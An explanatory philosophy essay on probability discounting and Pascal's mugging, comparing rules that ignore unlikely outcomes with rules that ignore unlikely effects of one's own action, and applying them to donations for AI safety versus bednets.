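# Ignoring unlikely outcomes versus ignoring unlikely effects of one's own action: probability discounting and AI risk reduction

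## Which small probability is at issue when AI safety is called a Pascal's mugging?

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some level as zero when choosing what to do. Philosophers call that level the discounting threshold, written *t* here. Discounting goes back to eighteenth-century puzzles about gambling. It now comes up in arguments about whether people should spend money and careers on preventing an AI catastrophe, in which advanced AI causes human extinction or an outcome about as bad and as lasting.

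Critics who call AI safety work a "Pascal's mugging" object to relying on a tiny probability, but it is often unclear which probability they mean. Outcome-based discounting means ignoring unlikely ways the world could turn out, whatever their cause. Difference-making discounting means ignoring unlikely cases in which one's own act changes the outcome. The distinction doesn't matter in most everyday choices, but the two approaches lead to very different conclusions about AI risk, because many informed people give the catastrophe a probability of several per cent, while the probability that one particular donor determines whether it happens is usually minute.

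### Expected value and the mugger

The complaint starts from a standard way of choosing under risk, which is to maximise expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Expected Value Fanaticism* (Kosonen 2025) gives the example of Charity A, which saves one person for certain, and Charity B, which has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. B will probably save nobody, but its expected value is ten lives, so someone who maximises expected value gives to B. The general form of this view is expected utility theory, where "utility" is a measure of how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

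Kosonen's Charity Z has a 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ people. Its expected value is also ten lives, so it too beats Charity A, but a donor who picks it lets someone die and will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the general view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently large good. More formally, the view is that for any probability *p* above zero and any finite value *u*, there is some value *U* so large that getting *U* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *u* for certain. If value has no upper limit, maximising expected value implies fanaticism, because *pU* is greater than *u* whenever *U* is greater than *u*/*p*.

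Fanaticism is hard to reject. Suppose someone has a year to live, and the devil offers a 0.999 probability of ten happy years instead, with immediate death otherwise. That seems worth taking. The devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of an extremely long life, and will almost certainly die soon. Anyone who wants to avoid that outcome must say that at least one of the trades was bad, or deny that a series of improvements is always an improvement overall.

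Yudkowsky (2007) gave the problem its popular name in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill a number of people too large for ordinary notation. Because a short sentence can specify a gigantic number, the stakes in a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned this into a dialogue with specific figures. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. Pascal maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet in exchange for an expected 100 happy days. If he had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have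 raised the offer.

The story extends easily to human extinction. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) puts the stranger in a pub, where he warns Pascal of a plague that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He explains that the brewery behind a certain ale also develops vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal had better buy him a pint.

Probability discounting is one way to turn these people away. Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that cases of very small probability should be "neglected and counted for nulls". He proposed this as an answer to the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every flip. The game has infinite expected monetary value, yet no sensible person would pay much to play.

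Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, collects three proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends a far lower threshold, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row. He regards the exact figure as partly up to the individual.

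Even Monton's threshold is enough to turn away Bostrom's mugger, but only by a factor of five.

### When the bad outcome is likely

In Bostrom's story, the outcome and the effect of Pascal's act have the same small probability, so there is no reason to distinguish them. Pascal has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of getting his thousand quadrillion days, and that is also the chance that handing over the wallet gets them for him, because nobody else would supply them. Someone who ignores unlikely outcomes would therefore refuse the deal, as would someone who ignores unlikely effects of their own acts.

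AI risk lacks this feature, which has led to much argument at cross purposes. Sceptics compare AI safety work to paying the mugger, and defenders reply that the risk is far too large for the comparison. For example, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure against or prevent one-in-a-million risks without feeling mugged, and that most people in AI safety do not think the risks they work on are extremely small. This is a fair point about the size of the risk, but the sceptic may have meant the probability that one's own action makes a difference.

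The philosopher Thornley (2026) thinks both parties are wrong, and illustrates why with a story in an April forum post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Everybody knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time, and that everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for the listener's wallet. The listener gives the stranger's claim a probability of 1 in a bajillion, where a bajillion is any absurdly large number. The stranger answers that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When the listener protests that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger says it can't be, because the outcome the stranger is offering to avert has a probability of 50%.

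Nobody should find that convincing. The 50% is the probability of hell if the listener does nothing. Handing over the wallet helps only if the stranger is telling the truth and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, and the probability of that is half of 1 in a bajillion. Multiplied by 10 bajillion people, this gives an expected benefit of five people in heaven rather than hell, so a maximiser of expected value would gladly hand over the wallet. Only the likelihood of the bad outcome differs from Bostrom's dialogue, and that doesn't affect whether the offer is a mugging.

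This is awkward for outcome-based discounting. Heaven and hell each have a probability of about one half whether or not the listener pays, which is far above any proposed threshold. A person who ignores only unlikely outcomes therefore ignores neither and hands over the wallet. If the purpose of discounting was to stop muggers, ignoring unlikely outcomes works against Bostrom's mugger but not Thornley's.

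The stranger's offer seems no better if God's coin is replaced with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth, so the wish to refuse does not seem to depend on the theology. The asteroid version came up in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, after a reader admitted that they might simply pay in a situation as bizarre as the original, because their ordinary sense of what is probable would no longer be worth much. But people also have reason to distrust strangers in alleys, and the wish to refuse may come partly from that distrust as well as from the small probability. A reputable charity with an equally small chance of success would be a better test, and intuitions about it are probably less unanimous.

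Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough that AI safety work is not a mugging. The reasons given are that the situation is unsettled and that most readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is thin as it stands, because a short chain of acquaintances shows that influence is possible but is weak evidence of how likely a reader's nudge is to change the fate of the world. The post's benchmark, 1 in a bajillion, is also very easy to beat. A chance of 1 in a million would beat it and still fall below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. The conclusion therefore depends on estimates of what particular people can achieve, which need an argument of their own.

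The answer also depends on who would be acting. Another LessWrong commenter defended the "but the risk is high" reply by saying that people usually offer it in debates about what society or the United States government should do, where everyone assumes that strong action could greatly reduce the risk. The response in that exchange accepted this point for governments but not for individuals. The inference from "catastrophe is likely" to "this is no mugging" requires the further premise that if catastrophe is likely, the agent in question has a good chance of averting it. That premise is plausible enough to leave unstated when the agent is a government, but it is what's in doubt when the agent is a single person wondering whether to change careers.

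The distinction predates Thornley's post. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a philanthropist, Evie, with $1,000 to give. Evie is convinced that preventing human extinction has the highest expected value, but she knows that her money has perhaps a 1 in a trillion trillion chance of preventing it. She could instead fund a global health programme that will very probably do a modest amount of good. Many people in her position prefer the health programme. In a footnote, Greaves and colleagues consider whether a policy of ignoring tiny probabilities could justify that preference. They answer that it could only if the policy applies to the difference Evie makes, because the tiny probability in her case "is the probability that she makes a difference, not the baseline probability of extinction".

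Kosonen's thesis, from the same year, treats the two thoughts as separate objections to work on existential risk. The Low Risks Argument is that catastrophes are so improbable that we should ignore them. The No Difference Argument is that the chance of *affecting* whether one occurs is so small that we should ignore it.

### One donation under both rules

A table makes the distinction exact for a donor deciding whether to give $10,000 to AI safety, compared with a baseline of doing nothing. Following Kosonen, the table divides the ways the world might be into three states, according to what happens under each option. The value at stake, *V*, is how much better the world is without the catastrophe than with it, and the catastrophe itself counts as zero.

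| | Catastrophe whatever the donor does | Catastrophe only if the donor does nothing | No catastrophe whatever the donor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0499999999 | 0.0000000001 | 0.95 |
| Donate | 0 | *V* | *V* |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | *V* |

The middle column is the difference-making state. Its probability here is 1 in 10 billion, and since the donation does no harm in this example, that is also the marginal risk reduction, written δ: the amount by which the act lowers the probability of catastrophe. The first two columns together give the 5% risk that the donor faces if they do nothing. (Real interventions can backfire. That calls for a fourth state, in which catastrophe happens only if the donor *gives*, and δ is then the probability of the middle column minus the probability of the fourth.)

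The 5% figure is the median that Kosonen reports from a survey of AI experts, published in 2018, about extremely bad outcomes from machines that outperform people at every task. The 1 in 10 billion is Kosonen's figure for how much a $10,000 gift would reduce the risk. It assumes a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe within a century, and that a billion dollars would remove one hundredth of that risk. The gift is one hundred-thousandth of a billion dollars, so its proportional share is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.00001, or 10⁻¹⁰. Strictly, the two figures are inconsistent, because starting from a 5% risk would give a δ of 1 in 200 million. The argument below works with either value of δ, and 1 in 10 billion is easier to follow because it is rounder.

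Without discounting, the expected value of doing nothing is 0.95 × *V* and that of donating is (0.95 + δ) × *V*, so the gift is worth δ × *V*. We can now set *t* at Buffon's 1 in 10,000.

Someone who discounts outcomes looks at the probability of catastrophe, which is about 5% either way, and at the probability of no catastrophe, which is about 95%. Both are far above *t*. Nothing drops out, and the gift keeps its full value of δ × *V*. (This treats "AI catastrophe" as a single outcome. Versions of the rule differ over how finely to divide outcomes.)

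Someone who discounts differences removes the middle column, because its probability is a million times smaller than *t*, and rescales the probabilities of the other two to add up to one. Donating and doing nothing lead to the same result in both remaining columns, so on this view the gift is worth nothing.

| | Probability to compare with *t* | Below 1 in 10,000? | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
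| Outcome-based discounting | Catastrophe: about 1 in 20 | No | δ × *V* |
| Difference-making discounting | The gift decides the matter: 1 in 10 billion | Yes | 0 |

The gap can be large in practice. Kosonen calculates that about 12 trillion people are still to live if humanity lasts another 87,000 years at a steady population of 11 billion. If *V* is those lives, δ × *V* is 1,200 lives in expectation. The same $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, saves about 2.5. A donor who discounts outcomes therefore has a strong case for AI safety, while a donor who discounts differences should buy bednets, even though they agree on every probability and value in the table.

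The table also shows why a high p(doom) does not by itself show that a donor has a large chance of averting catastrophe. The difference-making state is one of the states in which doing nothing leads to catastrophe, so its probability cannot exceed the baseline risk. If that risk is negligible, so is the chance of averting it. A large risk allows a large chance of averting it but does not guarantee one, since almost all of the 5% may be in the first column, where the catastrophe happens whatever the donor does.

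The zero in the last row depends on which threshold is used. It holds with Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, but not with Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion, because 1 in 10 billion is about 200,000 times larger. With Monton's threshold, even a donor who ignores unlikely effects of their own acts has to count the gift at its full δ × *V*.

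## What happens to AI risk if unlikely outcomes are ignored?

For the donor with $10,000, outcome-based discounting did not change the gift's value, because a 5% chance of catastrophe is too large to ignore. That conclusion treated "AI catastrophe" as one outcome and "ignore unlikely outcomes" as one rule, and both assumptions need refining. Kosonen's thesis sets out several rules that fit the description, and they give different results for extinction once its probability becomes small. At the probabilities most people give to an AI catastrophe, all of these rules take it into account. But they can still exclude the chance of an enormous future, which supplies much of the usual case for preventing extinction.

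### Three rules and one lottery

The simplest rule, Naive Discounting, is to remove every outcome whose probability is below the threshold *t*, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and then maximise expected value.

One of Kosonen's examples is a lottery that pays nothing with probability 0.49, $10 with probability 0.49 and $100 with probability 0.02. The threshold for ignoring an outcome is 0.03, which is far too high for real use but makes the arithmetic easy. Without discounting, the lottery is worth $6.90. A naive discounter ignores the $100 prize, is left with two equally likely outcomes, and values the lottery at $5.

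Tail Discounting orders the outcomes from worst to best, removes probability *t* from each end, and rescales the rest to total 1. An outcome keeps at least some of its probability if the chance of doing at least that well and the chance of doing at most that well are both greater than *t*. Kosonen calls such outcomes "normal". In the lottery, removing 0.03 from the top eliminates the whole 0.02 chance of $100 and takes 0.01 from the chance of $10. Removing 0.03 from the bottom reduces the chance of nothing. That leaves a 0.48 chance of $10 out of a total probability of 0.94, so the lottery is worth about $5.11.

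Absolutist Stochastic Discounting builds up the value of a prospect in steps from a neutral level of zero. If the possible good outcomes have values *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on, in rising order, their expected value is

P(at least *u*₁) × *u*₁ + P(at least *u*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + P(at least *u*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

This is another way of writing the ordinary sum. The discounter, however, stops adding at the first step whose probability is below *t*, and treats bad outcomes the same way, stepping down from zero. The lottery has a 0.51 chance of paying at least $10, which contributes $5.10. The discounter leaves out the next step, a further $90 with probability 0.02. In effect, the $100 prize counts as another $10 prize, whereas a naive discounter acts as if it could not happen.

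The three values are close together, but a second lottery separates the rules. It pays nothing with probability 0.49, $10 with probability 0.50 and $100 with probability 0.01. This is the first lottery with one hundredth of the probability moved from the $100 prize down to the $10 prize, so it is plainly worse. The naive discounter nevertheless values it at $5.05 and prefers it. Under each of the other two rules the lotteries tie, and Kosonen's versions of those rules break ties by undiscounted expected value, which picks the better lottery. (They have a different weakness: a trader can lead people who follow them through a series of swaps that leaves them sure to lose.)

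### Extinction by the hour

A naive discounter has to decide what counts as an outcome before comparing its probability with *t*. Kosonen calls this the outcome individuation problem. Suppose the risk of human extinction from AI is 5% over the next century. A century has about 877,000 hours, so if the risk is spread evenly, the probability of extinction in any particular hour is about 1 in 17.5 million. That is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. Monton's threshold is much lower, but the probability of extinction in any particular microsecond is below that too.

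A naive discounter who describes the future century by century takes an AI catastrophe seriously, while one who describes it hour by hour ignores it, even though they agree on every fact about AI. Survival can also be divided into more specific outcomes, and with enough detail, no outcome is above the threshold.

Kosonen finds that one obvious repair, counting equally good outcomes as the same outcome, doesn't go far enough. If a dart can land anywhere on a board and every point has a different value, each outcome has probability zero, so any threshold above zero excludes them all. The repair also fails for extinction. Extinction on 16 February differs slightly in value from extinction on 15 February, because people get one more day, so each date is a separate outcome and may be negligible even if extinction this century is nearly certain. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*,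 Kosonen says that ignoring a high overall risk on such grounds would be mad. That is surely right, so an acceptable way of dividing up outcomes must treat "an AI catastrophe this century" as a single outcome. But the only reason given for dividing them up that way is that it produces the right answer about extinction.

Even with that settled, Naive Discounting has a jump at the threshold. With Buffon's *t* of 1 in 10,000, suppose a project lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 1.01 in 10,000 to 0.99 in 10,000. Its marginal risk reduction, δ, is 2 in a million. Before the project, the risk is just large enough to count, so the naive discounter subtracts 0.000101 × *V*, where *V* is again the value at stake. Afterwards, the risk is below the threshold and the discounter subtracts nothing. The project therefore gets credit for eliminating the whole risk, about fifty times the reduction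 it achieved. A second project that lowers the risk from 0.99 to 0.97 in 10,000 does exactly as much good but gets no credit.

A company could also raise a risk from zero to just under *t* and, by this rule, do no harm. The overall risk from AI is probably not close enough to any threshold for this to matter much, but the risk from one company's next system might be.

Tail Discounting has no such jump, because the discounter always cuts exactly *t* from each end, however finely anyone describes the outcomes in between. If extinction is the worst possible outcome and its risk is 1.01 in 10,000, the cut removes 1 in 10,000 and leaves 1 in a million. The first project removes that remainder, so it gets about half the credit it deserves.

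### When extinction is improbable

If extinction is the worst possible outcome and its probability is below *t*, a tail discounter ignores it. Kosonen points out that a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. If such a future is likely enough, extinction falls somewhere in the middle of the range of outcomes, so a tail discounter doesn't ignore it.

Suppose the probability of extinction is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of Buffon's threshold, and the probability of a future worse than extinction is 10%.

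| | Worse than extinction | Extinction | Better than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.89999 |
| After cutting 0.0001 from each end | 0.0999 | 0.00001 | 0.89989 |

Rescaling divides each figure in the bottom row by 0.9998, which barely changes them. The tail discounter still counts the whole risk of extinction, which a naive discounter with the same threshold ignores.

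Kosonen thinks that both worse and better futures are likely enough. Human and animal suffering may already outweigh the good in the world and may continue to do so, or technology may make life much better for everyone. Neither possibility looks as unlikely as 1 in 10,000. This is plausible, but the more likely it is that the future will be worse than extinction, the less there is to gain, on average, by preventing extinction. The belief that keeps the risk in the calculation therefore also reduces *V*. It is also odd for a rule to count a small risk of extinction only because something even worse might happen, especially when that worse outcome has no connection with the choice.

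Absolutist Stochastic Discounting gives weight to small risks of extinction more directly. If extinction has a value of zero, survival has a value of *V* and the probability of extinction is *p*, then the chance of getting at least *V* is 1 − *p*. The prospect is worth (1 − *p*) × *V*, however small *p* is. Even a one-in-a-billion risk counts in full, because the view discounts only values that the world is unlikely to reach, and survival is very likely.

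The difficulty is that this requires an objective zero, and choices can depend heavily on where it lies. Kosonen illustrates this with money and a threshold of 0.02. A gamble has a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise wins $10, and the alternative is $1 for certain. People with no money can least afford the loss, but because it would take them below zero, they ignore it as too unlikely and take the gamble. People with $2,000 are certain to end up with at least $1,000, so they count the loss in full and take the sure dollar.

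### What probabilities people now give

These complications matter less for AI risk than they might, because most published estimates are far above the thresholds. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a 2023 survey, published in 2025, in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The survey used several wordings, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, the median was 10% for one and 5% for the others. Kauk put one of the questions to 241 language models and also got a median of 10%, but their answers probably reflect what people have written, so they add little independent evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individuals' estimates, which range from 99.9% for the computer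 scientist Roman Yampolskiy, through 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support that last figure or others like it. Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past cases, but an outcome-based discounter doesn't need an exact figure. The true risk would be below Buffon's threshold only if the median of 5% were more than 500 times too high, and below Condorcet's only if it were more than 7,000 times too high. Someone who wants to ignore the outcome needs to be confident that its probability is below 1 in 10,000, and the lack of data makes that confidence harder to defend.

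Some informed people do consider AI catastrophe unlikely enough to discount. LeCun's figure is below Buffon's threshold, and the middle 90% of the researchers' answers start at 0%, so at least about one in twenty researchers answered zero. If they are right, a naive discounter may ignore AI catastrophe altogether.

### The futures that drop out

These rules are most likely to discount very good futures. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of spreading through many galaxies and producing 10³⁰ lives. A maximiser of expected value would value that possibility at 10²⁵ lives, which outweighs everything else. With Buffon's threshold, naive and tail discounters ignore it, and an absolutist stochastic discounter treats it as no better than the best future that has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reached or surpassed.

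Kosonen considers an objection to work on existential risk called the Small Future Argument. If people ignore unlikely outcomes such as space settlement and digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), perhaps too few future lives remain for a tiny reduction in extinction risk to be worth much. Kosonen replies with a calculation for the $10,000 gift. Giving it to AI safety would save more lives in expectation than the 2.5 that bednets would save if the expected number of future lives is more than 25 billion, which is 2.5 divided by the gift's δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

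The calculation counts only people who live more than a century from now. With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, each year of survival adds about 137.5 million lives, so 25 billion lives take 182 years. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, an expected 182 years beyond the first century implies a total expected lifespan of 265 years for humanity, and a risk of about 0.38% a year, or 31% a century.

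This result holds even if remote possibilities are ignored. At a risk of 0.38% a year, humanity has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting another 2,000 years, which is above Buffon's threshold, and 264 of the 265 expected years fall within that period. A lower risk makes the case stronger. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Even if all of that were extinction, and the risk continued at the same rate, humanity could expect about 460 years beyond the first century, and the gift would be worth roughly six lives. Other causes need much more time: 900,000 years for pandemic prevention and 600 million for asteroid detection.

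The inputs are dated, since they come from work published between 2018 and 2022. The price of saving a life with bednets is from 2020 and the population projection is from 2019. The two assumptions behind the gift's δ come from a 2021 paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who meant the 0.1% risk as a cautious reading of a survey published in 2018. Starting from a 5% risk instead would cut the number of future lives required from 25 billion to 500 million. But if a billion dollars removed only a thousandth of the original 0.1%, rather than a hundredth, the gift would need 250 billion future lives. Humanity's expected lifespan would then have to be about 1,900 years, and Ord's one in six risk, if it continued every century, would be too high for that. The result is therefore more sensitive to how much the money reduces the risk than to whether space settlement is ignored.

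High estimates of risk also cause trouble of their own. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose objection Kosonen reports, argues that if humanity faces a high risk century after century, its future is probably short, and there is less to gain by saving it from any one danger. A simple model makes the point exact. Let *v* be the value of each century that humanity survives, and let *r* be the risk of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is

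*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Suppose an act removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Surviving the century is worth *v* for the century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, a total of *v*/*r*. The act is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out because a pessimist thinks there is more risk to remove but less future to protect, and the two effects balance exactly. Even an act that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one additional century of human life. On Kosonen's population figures, that is about 14 billion lives, far fewer than the astronomical numbers that usually appear in arguments about extinction. The gift still beats bednets on this model if it removes at least 1 part in 5 billion of the century's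 total risk. If that total is one in six, a reduction of 1 in 10 billion removes about 1 part in 1.7 billion of it, which is three times the threshold.

The future can still be very large if the risk is high now and falls later, for instance because the development of advanced AI is a dangerous period that humanity has to get through once. Writers on existential risk call this the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad thinks it is probably false, but that isn't enough for someone who discounts unlikely outcomes to ignore it. A 1% chance that humanity gets through the dangerous period and lasts another million years is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. Kosonen puts the population of such a future at 140 trillion, so even at 1% it contributes 1.4 trillion expected lives. Kosonen similarly argues that it would be overconfident to be almost certain that neither space settlement nor digital minds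 will happen, since nobody knows of a physical reason why they should be impossible.

### Muggings that use a likely outcome

Discounting was originally meant to stop people handing their wallets to strangers who promise huge rewards, and rules that ignore unlikely outcomes do this badly. Kosonen observes that a tail discounter or an absolutist stochastic discounter refuses Bostrom's mugger only if a reward as good as the one he offers is unlikely to come from any source. Suppose Pascal already thinks he has a 1% chance of going to heaven, and that heaven is worth the same 10¹⁸ happy days that the mugger promises. The probability of an outcome that good is then well above any proposed threshold, and the mugger's offer raises it by a further 10⁻¹⁶. Neither rule ignores that increase, so Pascal hands over his wallet, as he would without discounting, whereas the same rules would let him keep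 it if he had no hope of heaven.

The coin-toss case has this structure, since heaven and hell were both likely before the stranger spoke. A mugging about extinction has the same structure. The story of the £2 pint in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* works equally well if the pint is supposed to prevent an AI catastrophe rather than a plague. A tail discounter who thinks such a catastrophe is 5% likely must count any reduction in that probability, however small.

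Ignoring unlikely futures limits what a mugger can get, because it stops the mugger from raising the stakes indefinitely, but it doesn't offer much protection. At the bednet price, £2 saves about 0.0006 of a life. With Kosonen's 12 trillion future people at stake, buying the pint is the better use of the money if it has more than about a 1 in 20 quadrillion chance of saving them. That chance is a tenth of Monton's threshold, the lowest of the three. The discounter may therefore have to pay for a chance that all three thresholds would exclude if they applied to the effect of the purchase.

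The mugger in that story then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will now mug him at every waking moment, since he must always work out which of his possible actions is least likely to cause extinction. Tail Discounting does not generally free him from this. Kosonen acknowledges the complaint that the rule fails to capture what made discounting attractive, and describes a variant in which the discounter first subtracts what would happen if they did nothing, then cuts the tails from the differences. That variant lets Pascal refuse the pint, but only by ignoring unlikely effects of his own act.

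## What happens to AI safety work if unlikely effects of one's own action are ignored?

The reasoning that lets Pascal refuse the £2 pint also supports the No Difference Argument against work on existential risk. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen rates this argument the strongest of the three objections that discounting supports, because many people's chance of making a difference is plausibly below a reasonable threshold.

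### Bednets or AI safety

Kosonen finds that the argument fits most naturally with a family of rules called State Discounting, which generalise the donor's removal of the middle column from the three-column table. A state discounter removes every state whose probability is below *t*, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. If options tie, the state discounter chooses the one with the highest undiscounted expected value.

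In the version called Baseline State Discounting, the chooser defines the states by comparing each option separately with doing nothing. Suppose the donor can give $10,000 to either AI safety or the Against Malaria Foundation. Kosonen rounds the 2.5 lives saved by the bednets down to two and, for simplicity, treats saving them as certain. The table shows how much better each gift makes the world than doing nothing.

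| | Catastrophe whatever the donor does | Catastrophe unless the donor gives to AI safety | No catastrophe whatever the donor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0499999999 | 0.0000000001 | 0.95 |
| Gain from AI safety | 0 | *V* | 0 |
| Gain from bednets | 2 lives | 2 lives | 2 lives |

Without discounting, the AI safety gift saves 1,200 lives in expectation if *V* is 12 trillion lives, while bednets save two. With Buffon's threshold, the donor again drops the middle column and so values the AI safety gift at zero. Bednets save two people in every column, so the donor still values them at two lives and chooses them.

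A larger *V* would not help, because the donor multiplies it by zero. Even 10³⁰ future lives would count for less than the two people under the nets. The tie-breaker helps the AI safety gift only against options that are also worth zero. The donor prefers the gift to doing nothing if it is free, but would rather have a cup of coffee if the money could buy one.

The donor has to compare the gains from each gift rather than the total value of the world under each. Bednets don't affect whether the catastrophe happens, so a donor assessing them has no reason to remove the middle column. If the donor removed it only for the AI safety gift and then compared totals, rescaling would raise the probability of "no catastrophe" by 0.95 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 12 trillion lives at stake, that would credit the AI safety gift with about 1,140 lives it didn't save, enough to rank it above bednets. Kosonen's result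 depends on measuring each gift against doing nothing over the same set of states.

The answer also depends on the threshold and on the estimate of 1 in 10 billion for a $10,000 gift. If the probability is proportional to the size of the gift, it takes about $10 billion to reach Buffon's threshold, about $690 million to reach Condorcet's, and five cents to reach Monton's. Kosonen's estimates for $10,000 are lower for pandemic prevention (1 in 50 trillion) and asteroid detection (1 in 33,000 trillion). Of the three causes, only asteroid detection is below Monton's threshold.

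### When there are more than two options

Pairwise State Discounting compares options directly with each other, two at a time, instead of comparing each with doing nothing. The chooser defines the states afresh for each pair. When the donor compares AI safety with bednets, the bednets do better by two lives in the first and last columns, and AI safety does better by almost *V* in the middle one. The donor removes the middle column, so the bednets again come out ahead.

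Set-Dependent State Discounting means drawing up a single set of states for all the available options. It is the same as the pairwise rule when there are two options, but it can give a different answer when there are three.

Suppose a government that uses Buffon's threshold is choosing between a health programme and a large AI safety programme, which has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That chance is above the threshold, so the government counts it and chooses the large programme if enough lives are at stake. An adviser then mentions a small AI safety programme with a 0.7 in 10,000 chance of success, which would work only in cases where the large one would work too. If the government's discounting is set-dependent, it now considers two difference-making states. Either safety programme would prevent the catastrophe in the first (0.7 in 10,000), but only the large one would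 in the second (0.8 in 10,000). Both states are below the threshold, so the government ignores them and chooses the health programme.

The small programme changed the decision although nobody wanted to choose it. Kosonen thinks it implausible that adding more ways to help the far future could make it harder to justify helping at all. A baseline discounter avoids this because the comparison between the large programme and doing nothing stays the same whatever else is available. A pairwise discounter still prefers the large programme to the health programme, but can rank three options in a circle. Baseline State Discounting has a different fault. It can favour an option that is never better than its rival and sometimes worse.

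### Cutting off the largest gains and losses

Two further rules are the difference-making counterparts of Absolutist Stochastic Discounting and Tail Discounting. In both, the chooser first lists an act's gain or loss in each state, compared with doing nothing, and then limits the influence of the extremes.

In Baseline Stochastic Discounting, the chooser applies the absolutist rule's step-by-step sum to these gains and losses, again stopping before the first step whose probability is below *t*. In Baseline Tail Discounting, the chooser orders the effects from greatest loss to greatest gain and cuts off the tails.

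The $10,000 gift is worth nothing under either rule, since its only gain has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The rules give different results for actors with more influence. For example, a foundation's spending might have a 0.6 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe in which 12 trillion lives would be lost, and a separate 0.6 in 10,000 chance of preventing one in which 5 trillion would be lost. The threshold is again 1 in 10,000.

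| Rule | What the foundation counts | Value in lives |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Both gains in full | 1.02 billion |
| Baseline State Discounting, with a separate state for each gain | Neither gain | 0 |
| Baseline Stochastic Discounting | A 1.2 in 10,000 chance of gaining 5 trillion | 600 million |
| Baseline Tail Discounting | A 0.2 in 10,000 chance of gaining 5 trillion | About 100 million |

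The stochastic discounter treats the larger gain as if it were another gain of 5 trillion. The tail discounter cuts a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the best outcomes, which removes the whole chance of the larger gain and two thirds of the chance of the smaller one.

All these rules apply to harm as well as to benefit. One reader in the forum discussion *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* observes that small chances of averting an AI catastrophe come with small chances of causing one, and that people in the field disagree about which respected projects make things worse. A donor who ignores a 1 in 10 billion chance of helping will also ignore a 1 in 10 billion chance of backfiring. If an AI company's next system would raise the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 5.005%, the increase is half of Buffon's threshold, so a company that ignores unlikely effects of its own actions would treat the system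 as harmless. A company that ignores only unlikely outcomes would still have to count the increase, because a 5% chance of catastrophe is too high to ignore.

### Refusing the stranger in the alley

Thornley's stranger offers to make God's coin land heads in return for a wallet. Someone who ignores unlikely effects of their own action will refuse. Subtracting the baseline removes the even chance of hell from the calculation, leaving only a minute chance that paying changes the result, which they ignore. Increasing the number of people whose fate depends on the coin does not change this decision. To persuade them, the stranger has to become more believable, which is what most people would want before handing anything over.

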